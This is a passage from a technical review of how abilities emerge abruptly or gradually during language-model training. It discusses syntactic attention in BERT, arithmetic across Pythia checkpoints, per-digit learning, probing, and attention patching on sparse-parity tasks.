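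Promotion had nearly the opposite effect. At 100,000 steps, the model with promoted SAS had by far the worst loss, 2.39, but still matched ordinary BERT on BLiMP. According to Saphra's essay, promotion brought forward the jump in UAS, and the jump in grammar scores also came earlier. Chen and colleagues found that whenever they shifted the structure onset, the capabilities onset still followed it. Shifting the onset gives stronger evidence than disabling heads in a finished model.

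SAS is not strictly necessary for grammar. At 100,000 steps, the suppressed model scored 17 points above chance on BLiMP without the jump in UAS, about 70 per cent of ordinary BERT's 24-point margin. Chen and colleagues describe SAS as necessary for handling complex grammar, but they accept that the model eventually learns other ways to represent some of the information this requires.

The penalty may also have suppressed more than SAS. Many words are next to their parents, so a model that avoids attending to parents will often avoid attending to neighbours. The suppressed model did pay less attention to nearby tokens. That loss alone might lower BLiMP scores, since the benchmark's sentence pairs often depend on short phrases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could be a pattern closely associated with SAS rather than SAS itself. Penalising attention to equally close but grammatically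 unrelated words would help distinguish the effect of losing SAS from that of losing local attention.

### A competing strategy near step 6,000

With SAS suppressed, the loss had a break at about step 6,000, far earlier than the structure onset in ordinary training. The model had found another way to predict hidden words, which Chen and colleagues call the alternative strategy. They argue that it relies on the general content of a longer stretch of text and depends less on which words are close together.

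Chen and colleagues tested this by cutting short segments from 1,000 documents, hiding one token in each segment, and recording the probability the model gave the right token. In the suppressed model, predictions improved first for the longest segments and then for progressively shorter ones. In ordinary BERT, predictions improved for all lengths together at the structure onset. That difference may not be real, because they saved checkpoints less often by then and could have missed a sequence of changes in ordinary BERT.

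The longest segments gave the model only about ten tokens of context, so the result is weak evidence for a strategy based on distant words. The change in attention is more direct evidence, since the distance between two tokens was less predictive of how strongly the suppressed model attended from one to the other. Chen and colleagues write in the text that the suppressed model's attention had higher entropy (was more spread out) than ordinary BERT's, but in a figure caption they write that it had lower entropy.

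Lifting the suppression partway through training shows that the two strategies compete. The outcome depended on when the penalty ended:

- **Before the alternative strategy appeared:** SAS still formed. With a release at step 3,000, UAS jumped earlier and higher than in ordinary training.
- **While the alternative strategy was forming:** the model was worse on every measure than with a release at any other time.
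- **After the alternative strategy had formed:** UAS never made its usual jump, but the damage to the model's performance was limited.

A shorter recovery time doesn't explain the damage from a release during the change, because the pattern was the same when Chen and colleagues gave every model exactly 50,000 steps after its release. Every BLiMP task except ellipsis (sentences that leave out a repeated word or phrase) also followed this pattern.

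They explain this by saying that a model is fragile in the middle of a transition, so changing the loss then can push the weights somewhere from which they don't recover well. Competition between the strategies may be a more specific reason. A model released early has barely developed the alternative, so SAS is still the easiest way to reduce the loss. One released late already has an alternative that works. A model released in the middle has gone too far to develop SAS normally, but is no longer being pushed towards the alternative. This is only a plausible account, which could be tested by measuring both strategies at closely spaced checkpoints after the release.

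Brief suppression helped only slightly. At 100,000 steps, the loss was 1.75 after 3,000 steps of suppression and 1.77 without it. Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest test loss of the durations they tried, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit a little. By 300,000 steps, the two models had the same loss to two decimal places.

The competition also distinguishes BERT from parity. In the parity experiments, only the relevant bits give any lasting improvement, so no second-best solution competes with the right one. A language model can usually reduce its loss in several ways, and learning one can make another less useful. A skill may then appear late or never because the model has already learned a substitute.

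### How well the breaks hold up

UAS and BLiMP both count an answer as simply right or wrong, which can make a gradual change look sudden. If a head's attention to the parent grows from 0.30 to 0.34 while another word stays at 0.32, the guess changes from wrong to right even though the attention has barely moved. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced UAS with the average attention on the correct word. They replaced BLiMP accuracy with the relative probability p/(p + p̄), where p belongs to the acceptable sentence and p̄ to the other one. Both breaks remained clear. (The next section looks at how scoring can create jumps in arithmetic.)

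The breaks also remained when they plotted training against the size and movement of the weights instead of steps. The learning rate stopped rising at step 10,000 and was falling steadily by the structure onset, so no scheduled change explains the timing.

Chen and colleagues concede that better training settings might still remove the jumps altogether. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained BERT-Small, with 4 layers of 8 heads, at four learning rates from half to four times the one that Chen and colleagues used. SAS emerged at all four. This makes a badly chosen learning rate an unlikely explanation for the jumps, although the experiment used only two seeds per setting. Most other settings were left unchanged, so they could still be responsible.

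The most awkward result for SAS is that, among the 25 finished MultiBERTs models, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between UAS and either loss or BLiMP accuracy. They report R² values of −2821 and −317, which can't be right for a line fitted to the data in the usual way, since its R² would lie between 0 and 1. The lack of a pattern doesn't depend on those values, though, and Chen and colleagues describe it as clear from the plotted points.

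Saphra replies that random variation between seeds may be too small to reveal an effect. This is persuasive for BLiMP, where all the models scored roughly 0.83 to 0.84. UAS varied more, from about 0.38 to 0.46, so among models that have all developed SAS, having somewhat more of it seems to make little difference to BLiMP scores. There could still be a large difference between having SAS and not having it, which is what the suppression experiment tested.

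A correlation between finished models also gives no information about timing. For SAS to forecast the grammar gain by Howe's standard, runs with an earlier structure onset should also have an earlier capabilities onset. There are only three ordinary seeds, and they all change at about the same point, so their onsets vary too little to test this. The promoted runs add some variation, but only because Chen and colleagues intervened to produce it.

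### Looking for gradual change before the jump

In parity, the relevant weights move steadily while accuracy stays at chance. In BERT, a jump in UAS gives some warning of the grammar gain, but this only explains one abrupt change by another. It leaves open what happened before step 20,000 to make the heads specialise.

Nothing that Chen and colleagues measured clearly answers this. Their continuous version of UAS also jumps. The intrinsic dimension of the model's internal representations (roughly, the number of independent directions in which they vary) fell for most of training but rose while SAS was forming, so the rise marks the transition but doesn't predict it. The weights grew throughout training, but their size isn't specific to grammar, and there was no control to show how much they would have grown anyway.

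Catteau and colleagues asked how much text SAS requires. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the model trains on new text throughout, so SAS could appear late because the model needs more examples or because it needs more updates. To distinguish these explanations, Catteau and colleagues trained on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens, repeating each set many times and masking the same tokens each time.

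With small training sets, the models soon began to memorise their examples, and SAS did not emerge. With large enough sets, UAS jumped during training, and the error on new text dropped at the same time. The four most common grammatical relations all appeared at about the same set size. The largest set contains only 7.7 million tokens, repeated 64 times over a run of 15,000 steps, whereas the BERT-Base models had processed 2.6 billion tokens before their structure onset. The two experiments differ in model size and sequence length, but the comparison suggests that BERT-Base was held back mainly by too few updates rather than too few different sentences.

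Catteau and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 steps in the 15,000-step runs, and the rise in UAS still looked abrupt. They plotted averages over several seeds, which would tend to smooth out jumps that happened at different times. However, their UAS uses a single best head for all relations, so its values aren't comparable with Chen and colleagues'.

For a gradual precursor, the best evidence is theoretical. Catteau and colleagues analysed a simplified attention layer that has to find the one informative token in a sequence of otherwise random ones. Let m be how closely a head aligns with the feature that marks the informative token. With new examples throughout training, a very small starting alignment and infinitely small steps along the average gradient, m initially follows

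$$m(t)=m(0)\,e^{Ct}$$

where C depends on how sharply the loss curves downwards in the direction of that feature. If C is 1 and m starts at 0.001, it takes 4.6 units of time to reach 0.1, but only another 1.6 to reach 0.5. (The second figure is approximate, because the formula holds only while m is small.) About three quarters of the wait would pass before the alignment reached even 0.1, though it would be growing at a constant percentage rate the whole time.

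The early growth is like that in the previous section's example with two numbers still to learn. That example has a much shorter plateau than three-bit parity.

If BERT's heads behave like this, a plot of syntactic attention on a logarithmic scale should show it rising in a straight line well before step 20,000. Chen and colleagues' continuous measure, plotted on an ordinary scale, would not reveal a rise from 0.001 to 0.01. The logarithmic plot would have to subtract the attention that words give to any close neighbour, or the trend could reflect a growing preference for nearby words.

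### Grammar in next-token models

SAS also appears in models other than BERT. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* treats SAS and induction heads as two signs of a single early transition, in which models rapidly develop specialised heads. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* notes that batch size affects the emergence of both in a similar way. This supports the idea that a common factor influences their timing, but similar timing doesn't mean that the heads depend on each other or have the same effects.

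More recent work on individual rules of grammar complicates the idea that specialised heads come first. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) studied delayed gains on several BLiMP phenomena. For each one, it measured attention from the word that decides whether the sentence is acceptable to the earlier word it depends on. The largest changes around the time of the gain occurred in a few heads, which differed between phenomena. Attention clearly increased in some layers but stayed the same or declined in others. Averaging over all heads, or over all of BLiMP, would therefore mix changes from different parts of the model.

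Subject–verb agreement is a counterexample to attention heads coming first. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracks agreement through training in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model and in ten seeds of the 410-million-parameter model. The models learned agreement early, at first through many neurons spread across the network. The parts responsible kept changing after performance stabilised. In the one-billion-parameter model, two attention heads controlled agreement early on, but by the end of training a different head controlled it and the circuit was much smaller.

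This finding covers only one rule of grammar, in models that predict the next token, so it doesn't contradict the result for BERT's average BLiMP score. But it means that the attention heads in a finished model don't reliably show when or how the skill began. Someone who tracked only the final head in the one-billion-parameter model would conclude that the model learned agreement later than it did.

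## Arithmetic in Pythia checkpoints

A model's score on subtraction problems can stay close to zero while it learns a good deal about subtraction, and then rise steeply. This is because most tests give no credit for a near miss, such as answering 157 to "226 − 68 =", and a model will almost never guess the exact answer, whereas it can score 50 per cent by guessing when it has to choose between two versions of a sentence. Arithmetic is therefore a good test of whether a sudden gain comes from the model or from the scoring, and three studies have tracked it through Pythia's checkpoints.

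### Frequent and rare numbers

Biderman and colleagues put questions such as "What is 24 times 7?" to the Pythia models trained on deduplicated data. The first number ranged from 0 to 99 and the second from 1 to 50, and the prompt included 0, 4 or 16 worked examples. They also counted how often each first number had appeared in the text the model had processed so far. The table shows multiplication accuracy for the most frequent tenth of the first numbers minus accuracy for the least frequent tenth, in percentage points.

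| Step | 160M, 16 examples | 1B, 16 examples | 2.8B, 16 examples | 12B, 16 examples | 12B, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 14.0 | 11.6 | 5.4 |
| 39,000 | 5.4 | 16.0 | 30.6 | 37.8 | 16.2 |
| 65,000 | 2.8 | 11.0 | 24.8 | 49.2 | 20.2 |
| 91,000 | 3.2 | 12.8 | 47.0 | 54.2 | 26.0 |
| 117,000 | 2.0 | 10.4 | 64.4 | 63.4 | 36.2 |
| 143,000 | 3.0 | 12.2 | 66.6 | 62.4 | 42.2 |

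Each group contains ten first numbers with 50 problems each, so a gap has a standard error of up to about 3 points. The 12B model's one-point drop at the end is well within that.

Biderman and colleagues describe a "phase change" after step 65,000, when frequency began to matter in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. This fits the 2.8B model fairly well, since its gap grew from 24.8 to 64.4 points over the next 52,000 steps, although that is more than a third of the run, which is long for a transition. The description doesn't fit the 12B model, whose gap had already reached 37.8 points by step 39,000. It may be based more on the study's other tasks, addition and general-knowledge questions.

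The checkpoints in the table are 26,000 steps (about 55 billion tokens) apart, so they can't show how quickly the gap grew between them. In the 12B model with 16 examples, just over half of the increase in the gap came between the first two checkpoints, so a single jump could account for no more than that.

The gap also measures skill only indirectly, because it would be zero both for a model that got everything wrong and for one that got everything right. The 12B model's gap of 62.4 points at the end of training means that it got at least 62.4 per cent of the problems with frequent numbers right, and at most 37.6 per cent of those with rare numbers. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of exposure either, because frequent numbers may be easier to work with. Small and round numbers are common in text, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87.

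If exposure matters, the model might learn each number suddenly once that number has appeared often enough in training. Average accuracy would still rise gradually, because different numbers would reach that point at different times. Measuring accuracy for each number at closely spaced checkpoints would show whether this happens.

Biderman and colleagues found that models with fewer than a billion parameters did poorly at addition, even late in training and with 16 examples. Every model size with ten seeds falls below a billion parameters, so the runs best suited to Howe's kind of forecasting test come from models that hardly learn to add.

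### Repeating the question instead of answering it

A model can also score badly because it doesn't answer in the format the test expects. In *MathCAMPS*, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) generated 4,900 mathematical problems covering 44 skills from the US curriculum for kindergarten to eighth grade. They gave Pythia-12B one worked example before each problem and tracked the seven skills on which the final checkpoint scored at least 30 per cent.

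At step 28,000, the model did best at adding and subtracting within 5, a kindergarten skill. By step 57,000, its accuracy on that skill was 37 per cent, and its other best results were on two first-grade skills involving word problems with numbers up to 20. About midway through training, it started to become proficient at evaluating simple powers, such as squares and cubes. Schools teach powers in sixth grade, so the model didn't strictly follow the order of the curriculum. It may have learned powers early because a short list of memorised facts covers most small squares and cubes.

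Mishra and colleagues noticed that early checkpoints often repeated the question word for word, but by step 57,000 the model often gave a response. Some of the improvement between these two checkpoints, which are 61 billion tokens apart, could therefore come from the model learning to answer questions rather than repeat them.

Biderman and colleagues' results suggest the same problem. With 16 examples in the prompt, the 2.8B model had a gap of 66.6 points at the end of training, so it solved at least two thirds of the multiplications with frequent numbers. With no examples, its gap was only 4.0 points. The model had clearly learned some multiplication, but whether the test detected it probably depended on the prompt. Comparing the probability of the right answer only with the probabilities of other numbers would reduce this problem, because any probability the model gave to text other than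 numbers would not count against it.

### Rules that each narrow down the answer

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how models produce answers to arithmetic problems, mainly in Llama3-8B, and found similar results in Pythia-6.9B. Their prompts contained only the problem, such as "226 − 68 =", and every number, including the answer, was a single token. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons in the middle and later layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, are enough for this.

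Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. The model's answer is the number that gets the most combined support from these rules. Nikankin and colleagues call this set of rules a "bag of heuristics".

An idealised example shows how arithmetic differs from parity. Suppose the right answer is 158 and a model starts by spreading its probability evenly over 1,000 numbers. Each rule then removes the numbers that don't fit it, although real neurons only make some numbers more likely than others.

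| Rules learned | Numbers left | Loss (nats) | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| Answer is between 150 and 180 | 31 | 3.4 | 3.2% |
| Answer ends in 8 | 100 | 4.6 | 1% |
| Both | 3 | 1.1 | 33% |

Learning the first rule lowers the loss by about 3.5 nats and learning the second lowers it by about 2.3 nats, whichever the model learns first. Gradient descent can therefore learn arithmetic rules one at a time, which it cannot do with the relevant bits in parity. Accuracy improves much less evenly, because a model that has learned only one of the rules is still wrong at least 96 per cent of the time.

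Nikankin and colleagues analysed Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The share of the final model's heuristic neurons that already followed their final rule grew gradually. At each checkpoint, these neurons accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the contribution from all heuristic neurons. The other heuristic neurons followed rules that later disappeared.

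Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the model depended on the rules. At each checkpoint, they took 50 problems per operator that the model had answered correctly and disabled neurons whose rules applied to each problem. Disabling 25 in each layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every checkpoint, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen important neurons reduced it much less. The rules were therefore the main source of correct answers throughout, and they conclude that the mechanism emerged steadily rather than abruptly.

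The gradual growth is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it first appears. The measure compares each checkpoint with the final model, so it must reach 100 per cent at the end. It would also rise if neurons swapped rules during training without changing how well the model did arithmetic. The number of heuristic neurons does not show how well a model can do a problem either. In Llama3-8B, problems the model got wrong had more relevant heuristic neurons on average than those it got right, but together these neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer.

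A bigger limitation is that the analysis starts after the model had acquired much of the skill. Nikankin and colleagues began at step 23,000, after 48 billion tokens of training, because it was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance. Before then, the rules may have accumulated gradually, with accuracy rising alongside them, or they may have had little effect on accuracy until enough of them overlapped. The model could also have used a different method at first, such as memorising answers. Pythia has 33 public checkpoints before step 23,000, so researchers could test these possibilities without training a new model.

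### Four digits that must all be right

The effect of scoring is easy to calculate for exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. Suppose a model writes a four-digit answer one digit at a time and gets each digit right with the same independent probability.

| Probability of each digit | Whole answer right | Total loss on the answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (guessing) | 0.01% | 9.2 |
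| 0.5 | 6% | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 41% | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 81% | 0.2 |

The losses assume that the model assigns the right digit this probability every time. As the probability of each digit rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss falls by 70 per cent but exact match rises by only 6 points. The much smaller rise from 0.8 to 0.95 adds about 40 points.

These probabilities multiply like the blocks' advantages in the worked parity example. But for digits, the multiplication happens only in the scoring. During training, the loss adds up the digits,

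$$-\ln p_1-\ln p_2-\ln p_3-\ln p_4$$

so how strongly training pushes towards the right first digit doesn't depend directly on how well the model predicts the other three. In the parity network, multiplication also slowed the learning itself, whereas exact match changes only how the learning looks.

Partial progress is also much easier to see in arithmetic. Researchers can score each digit separately or measure the probability the model assigns to the right answer. A parity network's output shows almost no comparable sign of progress until the transition.

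The assumption that digit errors are independent also matters. If a model gets every digit right on half the problems and every digit wrong on the rest, its digit accuracy and exact match score are both 50 per cent, whereas independent errors would give an exact match score of 6 per cent. Real errors are probably not independent, because a mistake in carrying can affect several digits.

Pythia doesn't always write numbers one digit at a time. Every answer in Nikankin and colleagues' problems was a single token, so there were no separate digit probabilities to multiply together. The model still needs to get every digit right to choose the correct token. If the correct answer ends in 8, adding up the probabilities of all the numbers that end in 8 would show how well the model predicts the last digit. None of the accuracies these studies report for Pythia counts individual correct digits.

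### Digits learned one at a time

Scoring each digit separately doesn't always produce a smooth curve. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with about 10 million parameters only on addition. Each problem added four numbers below 1,000, as in 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, and every character was a separate token. The models learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and the units. The training loss dropped sharply as they learned each digit.

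Exact-match scoring shows little of this sequence. A model that knows the thousands digit and guesses the other three gets the whole answer right 0.1 per cent of the time. Accuracy rises to 1 per cent with two digits learned, 10 per cent with three and 100 per cent with all four, so nine tenths of the gain comes from the last of four similar steps. The scoring makes learning look more sudden than it is, but the individual steps are also sharp.

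The order is the reverse of how people learn to add, since they start with the units and carry to the left. The reason is related to parity. The units digit of the answer is the sum of the four units digits with any tens removed. If a learner knows only three of those digits and the fourth is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, all ten results are equally likely. Parity works the same way, with odd and even in place of the ten digits. Zhao and colleagues prove that no single input digit gives any information about the hundreds, tens or units digit of the answer. The thousands digit is the exception, because large hundreds digits in the input make a large total more likely.

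Knowing the carry makes a single digit in a sum informative about the result. In a simpler sum of two digits, one of which is 7, the last digit of the result must be 7, 8 or 9 if nothing carries over, and between 0 and 6 if a ten carries over. If the carry is unknown, the last digit could be anything. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model learns about carries because carries help predict the higher digits, and that this knowledge then makes the lower digits learnable.

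One experiment replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit. The lower digits stayed close to chance even after hundreds of thousands of steps. The noise from the random digits might have caused this, so a second experiment kept the correct answers but left the thousands digit out of the loss. The models in that experiment wrote the units first, and the three lower digits again stayed near the 90 per cent error rate of guessing. The models therefore needed to learn the thousands digit to learn the others within the time available.

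This makes addition a mixture of the two patterns. Each lower digit resembles parity because parts of the input are useless on their own. But unlike in sparse parity, the model can make early progress by learning the first digit, which then helps it learn the rest. The result may not apply to Pythia, because its training data is ordinary text with little arithmetic and its tokenizer can represent a multi-digit number as one token.

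### Number representations that strengthen smoothly

A model can also learn about a number's digits from ordinary text when the whole number is a single token. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained a transformer with about 300 million parameters on educational web text, using a tokeniser in which every number from 0 to 999 is one token. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal values as input, to predict each number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit. The probe's input was the number's embedding, the list of values that represents the token before the first layer.

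By the end of training, the probe could identify the last digit for about 87 per cent of numbers, compared with 10 per cent by guessing. Its accuracy rose smoothly throughout training, and so did the strength of repeating patterns in the embeddings with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The whole run covered 9.4 billion tokens, and Pythia had processed that many by about step 4,500. Pythia's data and tokeniser are different, but its number representations could well have formed long before step 23,000.

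A model can have a useful representation of numbers without knowing how to add them. When Fu and colleagues later trained the model on additions of six and nine digits, it learned much faster than a model whose training text had contained randomly substituted numbers. This suggests that the representations help, although the substitution would also have removed other knowledge about numbers. They also trained new models only on sums of single-token numbers, using two seeds with each optimiser. With one optimiser, one model suddenly generalised long after fitting its training examples, while the other never generalised. Smooth learning about numbers in text therefore doesn't imply that a model will learn addition smoothly.

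A visible pattern in a model's embeddings is weaker evidence than a successful probe. The same repeating patterns appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. An LSTM, an older type of neural network, showed even stronger patterns than the transformer after training on the same text, but probes of its embeddings did no better than chance.

### Information that the input already contains

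A successful probe can be misleading too. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers to halve a number if it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. One model read and wrote numbers in base 8, where the last digit is the remainder after division by 8. It fitted its training examples early but didn't generalise to new numbers until about step 44,000. The table shows how often linear probes were right at different stages.

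| What the probe reads | Remainder after division by 16 | First digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The input digits | 100% | 60.7% |
| Untrained model | 100% | 85.2% |
| Model at step 2,000 | 100% | 93.9% |
| Model at step 160,000 | 100% | 99.5% |

Probes could read the remainder perfectly both before training and at step 2,000. The remainder depends only on the last two digits, so any model that keeps track of the digits and their positions also retains this information. Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that probes could read remainders of this kind from an untrained Pythia-160M with accuracy well above chance.

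The first digit of the answer depends on several input digits, and training did raise the score for this digit. The score was already 85.2 per cent with an untrained model and reached 93.9 per cent by step 2,000, a gain of only 8.7 of the eventual 14.3 points.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez also measured how useful the model's encoder (the part that reads the number) was at different stages of training by freezing it and training a new decoder (the part that writes the answer) for 1,000 steps on 1,000 numbers. The new decoder reached 30 per cent accuracy with the encoder from step 2,000, 33 per cent with the one from step 10,000, and 60 per cent with the one from step 50,000. The probe suggests that much of the learning about the first digit had happened by step 2,000, but the encoder became far more useful only later. The reuse experiment had only one seed, but it is a reason not to treat a probe's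 accuracy as the fraction of a skill that the model has learned.

In sparse parity, the extreme case, a probe can read every relevant bit from an untrained network that preserves its input, because those bits are part of the input. The network has made no progress, since it hasn't learned which bits matter or how to combine them. Decodable information is a sign of partial progress only if it goes beyond what a probe can decode from the input or an untrained model. Even then, the model may not be using it, and checking that requires an intervention such as disabling the relevant neurons.

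Fu and colleagues' result passes the first of these checks. Their model received each number as an arbitrary token, and they tested the probe on numbers left out of its training. The random initial embedding of 158 doesn't encode that the number ends in 8, so the model must have learned this from text. The result doesn't show whether the model used the last digit in any calculation.

### Whether arithmetic is sudden in Pythia

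The three Pythia studies don't establish that arithmetic appears suddenly. The multiplication gap in the 12B model grew over at least 100,000 steps, and the 6.9B model's heuristic neurons kept changing for 120,000 steps. Arithmetic in these models seems to consist of many partly separate skills, some of which kept developing for most of training.

The published Pythia results don't rule out sudden gains in arithmetic. The checkpoints with published results are too far apart to show how fast any single gain happened, and averages over hundreds of problems could hide sharp gains on individual ones. The first published multiplication result is from step 13,000, so it's unclear whether performance was flat before then. A sudden gain on a particular digit or type of problem is plausible, given the results from models trained only on addition.

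A dense record of early training is missing. Researchers could test the 6.9B or 12B model at every 1,000th step from 1,000 to 23,000, using one fixed set of problems with and without worked examples. For each operation, Biderman and colleagues' range of numbers gives 5,000 problems, or 115,000 short prompts over 23 checkpoints. Researchers should record exact match, the probability of the right answer among all numbers, and the probability of its last digit.

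If the probability of the right answer rose steadily while exact match jumped, the apparent suddenness would come from the scoring. If both jumped at the same step on most problems, the transition in arithmetic would be real. If they jumped at different steps for different problems, the smooth average would consist of many small transitions. Repeating Nikankin and colleagues' neuron-disabling test at the same checkpoints would show whether the rules were already producing the correct answers when accuracy first rose.

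## Single tasks across ten Pythia seeds, and a parity task trained for comparison

Averages over many problems can hide sudden gains on single ones, so Baherwani and colleagues tracked four prompts individually through the ten runs of each Pythia size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They also trained a small transformer to compute sixteen sparse parities at once, because they knew exactly where the attention heads should attend in that task, unlike in ordinary text.

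### Four prompts in fifty models

| Task | What the model sees | Right token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| String repetition | A string, then the same string without its last token | The missing token | All 160M and 410M models learned it, but some smaller ones never did |
| In-context repetition | A word split into "atten" and "tion", and later "atten" again | "tion" | Even small models learned it early |
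| Pattern completion | A numbered list | The next number | Larger models learned it earlier |
| Indirect object | A sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | Most models of about the size of GPT-2 small (124M) failed |

A checkpoint passes if it gives the right token a higher probability than any other token. Baherwani and colleagues test the final checkpoint first. If it passes, they find the earliest passing checkpoint by binary search, which takes about eight tests instead of 154. The search assumes that a model never loses the skill once it has learned it, which they report is true in practice.

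Larger models learned earlier on average, but models of the same size with different seeds learned at very different steps. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, Baherwani's blog post about the work, describes a jump to about 0.6.

The strict pass mark probably isn't the only reason that some small models fail. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, made 80 versions of a model with half a billion parameters by resetting its top layers to random values, then trained each version further on news and multiple-choice questions. When a tenth of this text was questions, the versions split into two groups, one scoring close to zero and the other at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The split remained when they measured loss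 instead of accuracy. This shows that the seed alone can determine whether a model succeeds or fails, but not when in training the versions diverged, because they compared only finished models.

### Giving an earlier checkpoint its later attention

To find out what changed at a jump, Baherwani and colleagues compared the checkpoint just after it with the one just before. A head's attention weights determine where it reads, and its values determine what it brings back. Attention patching replaces only the weights:

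1. They run the later checkpoint on the prompt and store every head's attention pattern.
2. They run the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but with one head using its stored pattern. The values that this head reads, and all the other heads and layers, still belong to the earlier checkpoint.
3. They record how much the right token's probability changes.
4. After repeating this for every head, they select the 16 heads with the largest effect.
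5. They impose the patterns of the selected heads together.

Before choosing the 16 heads, they discard attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token. Heads that were starting to become sinks also ranked highly, so the rule excludes any head whose attention to the first token increases at every position between the two checkpoints.

Imposing the 16 patterns on the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the jump and made the right token its most likely prediction one checkpoint early. Baherwani and colleagues don't give an average percentage recovered across tasks and seeds. Imposing fewer patterns recovered less, so the skill depended on several heads. For string repetition, these included a previous-token head and a head that attended to the token to be copied. Both had spread their attention roughly evenly before the jump. In the indirect-object task,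 one head put considerable weight on "John" before the jump, then moved most of it to "Mary".

This is good evidence that attention was the missing part, and it also means that the earlier model could already use the right information once its heads attended to the right positions. That fits the theory of Zucchet and colleagues, in which the weights that process a token start to improve before attention can focus on it. Imposing the patterns on much earlier checkpoints would show how early the rest of the model could use this information.

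But patching doesn't show whether attention was improving unseen before the jump, the way the relevant weights improve in parity. To find out, researchers would have to track each head's attention to the relevant tokens through all the earlier checkpoints. The missing attention could have been developing slowly, or it could have started to improve only in the last thousand steps.

Patching can also overstate the role of attention. In a copying task, attending to the right token largely determines the answer. A head's attention pattern depends on the output of lower layers, so an improvement in a lower layer can appear as better attention higher up. Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments illustrate this, since supplying previous-token attention alone hardly changed the plateau. Baherwani and colleagues also select the heads on the same prompt they use to measure the combined effect, which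 makes a large result more likely.

### Sixteen parities in one transformer

In the parity task, a transformer reads 16 random bits, written as 0 and 1, and then predicts 16 more. Each new bit is the parity of three of the first 16, so it is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise. The rule is

$$y=Ax \bmod 2$$

where x is the list of input bits, y is the list of output bits, and A is a grid of zeros and ones with one row for each output. The three ones in a row mark the relevant bits. A stays the same throughout a run, and each row has 560 possible sets of three.

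One layer with eight heads is enough to solve the parity task. If a head spreads its attention evenly over the right three bits, it outputs their average, which is 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. The neurons after it only have to map these four values to 0, 1, 0 and 1. But a head that attends to only two of the three bits gives no useful information about the answer, just as in ordinary sparse parity.

The loss had long plateaus separated by sudden drops. Baherwani and colleagues calculated the loss separately for each output bit and found that each drop came from learning one row of A. An unlearned bit has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so learning one of the sixteen rows lowers the average loss on the outputs by 0.043 nats. Models with different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times.

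They also measured how widely each head spreads its attention, using entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{i,j}s_{ij}\ln s_{ij}$$

Here s_ij is the average attention weight from output position i to input bit j. For a single output, the entropy is 2.77 when attention is spread evenly over all 16 bits and 1.10 when it is spread evenly over three. In one run, two heads jointly learned the row for one output between steps 2,500 and 3,000, as their entropy fell sharply and the loss on that output dropped to zero.

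The entropy fell with the loss rather than before it, so it couldn't be used to predict the drop. But this doesn't rule out hidden progress, because entropy hardly changes with a small improvement. Suppose a head gives each of the right three bits 20 per cent more weight than an even share. Their combined weight rises from 18.75 to 22.5 per cent, but the entropy falls only from 2.773 to 2.768. The weight on the right bits would be a much better progress measure.

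The task gets harder as the number of input bits grows. With 8 bits, the transformer could learn every version. With 16, it had most trouble when each output depended on about half of them. With 32, it almost never learned the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all 32. The parity of all the bits is very hard for the ordinary networks that Shoshani and Shamir studied. It is probably easy here because a transformer starts with nearly even attention, which is already the right pattern and gives the share of bits that are 1.

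The length of the plateau also depends on the architecture. More attention heads consistently helped, which Baherwani and colleagues tentatively attribute to each head searching for a pattern independently. More layers either made no difference or hurt learning, and models with 8 or 12 layers did not learn the task within 10,000 steps. MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with learned mixing weights that are the same for every input, learned the task about ten times as fast as the transformer. Much of the plateau therefore comes from how attention learns rather than from the parity task alone.

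### Supplying the right attention during training

Baherwani and colleagues tested this directly with a method from Gopalani and Hu's *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025). Gopalani and Hu trained small transformers on several artificial tasks. In the main task, the model reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16. It must repeat the first number, then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, subtracting 17 whenever the sum is 17 or more. For an input beginning 5, 9, 14, the output begins 5, 14, 6.

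The right attention pattern is known in this task too. Gopalani and Hu measure how close a head is to it by

$$\text{progress}=\frac{\sum_{\text{correct pairs}}|a_{ij}|}{\sum_{\text{all pairs}}|a_{ij}|}$$

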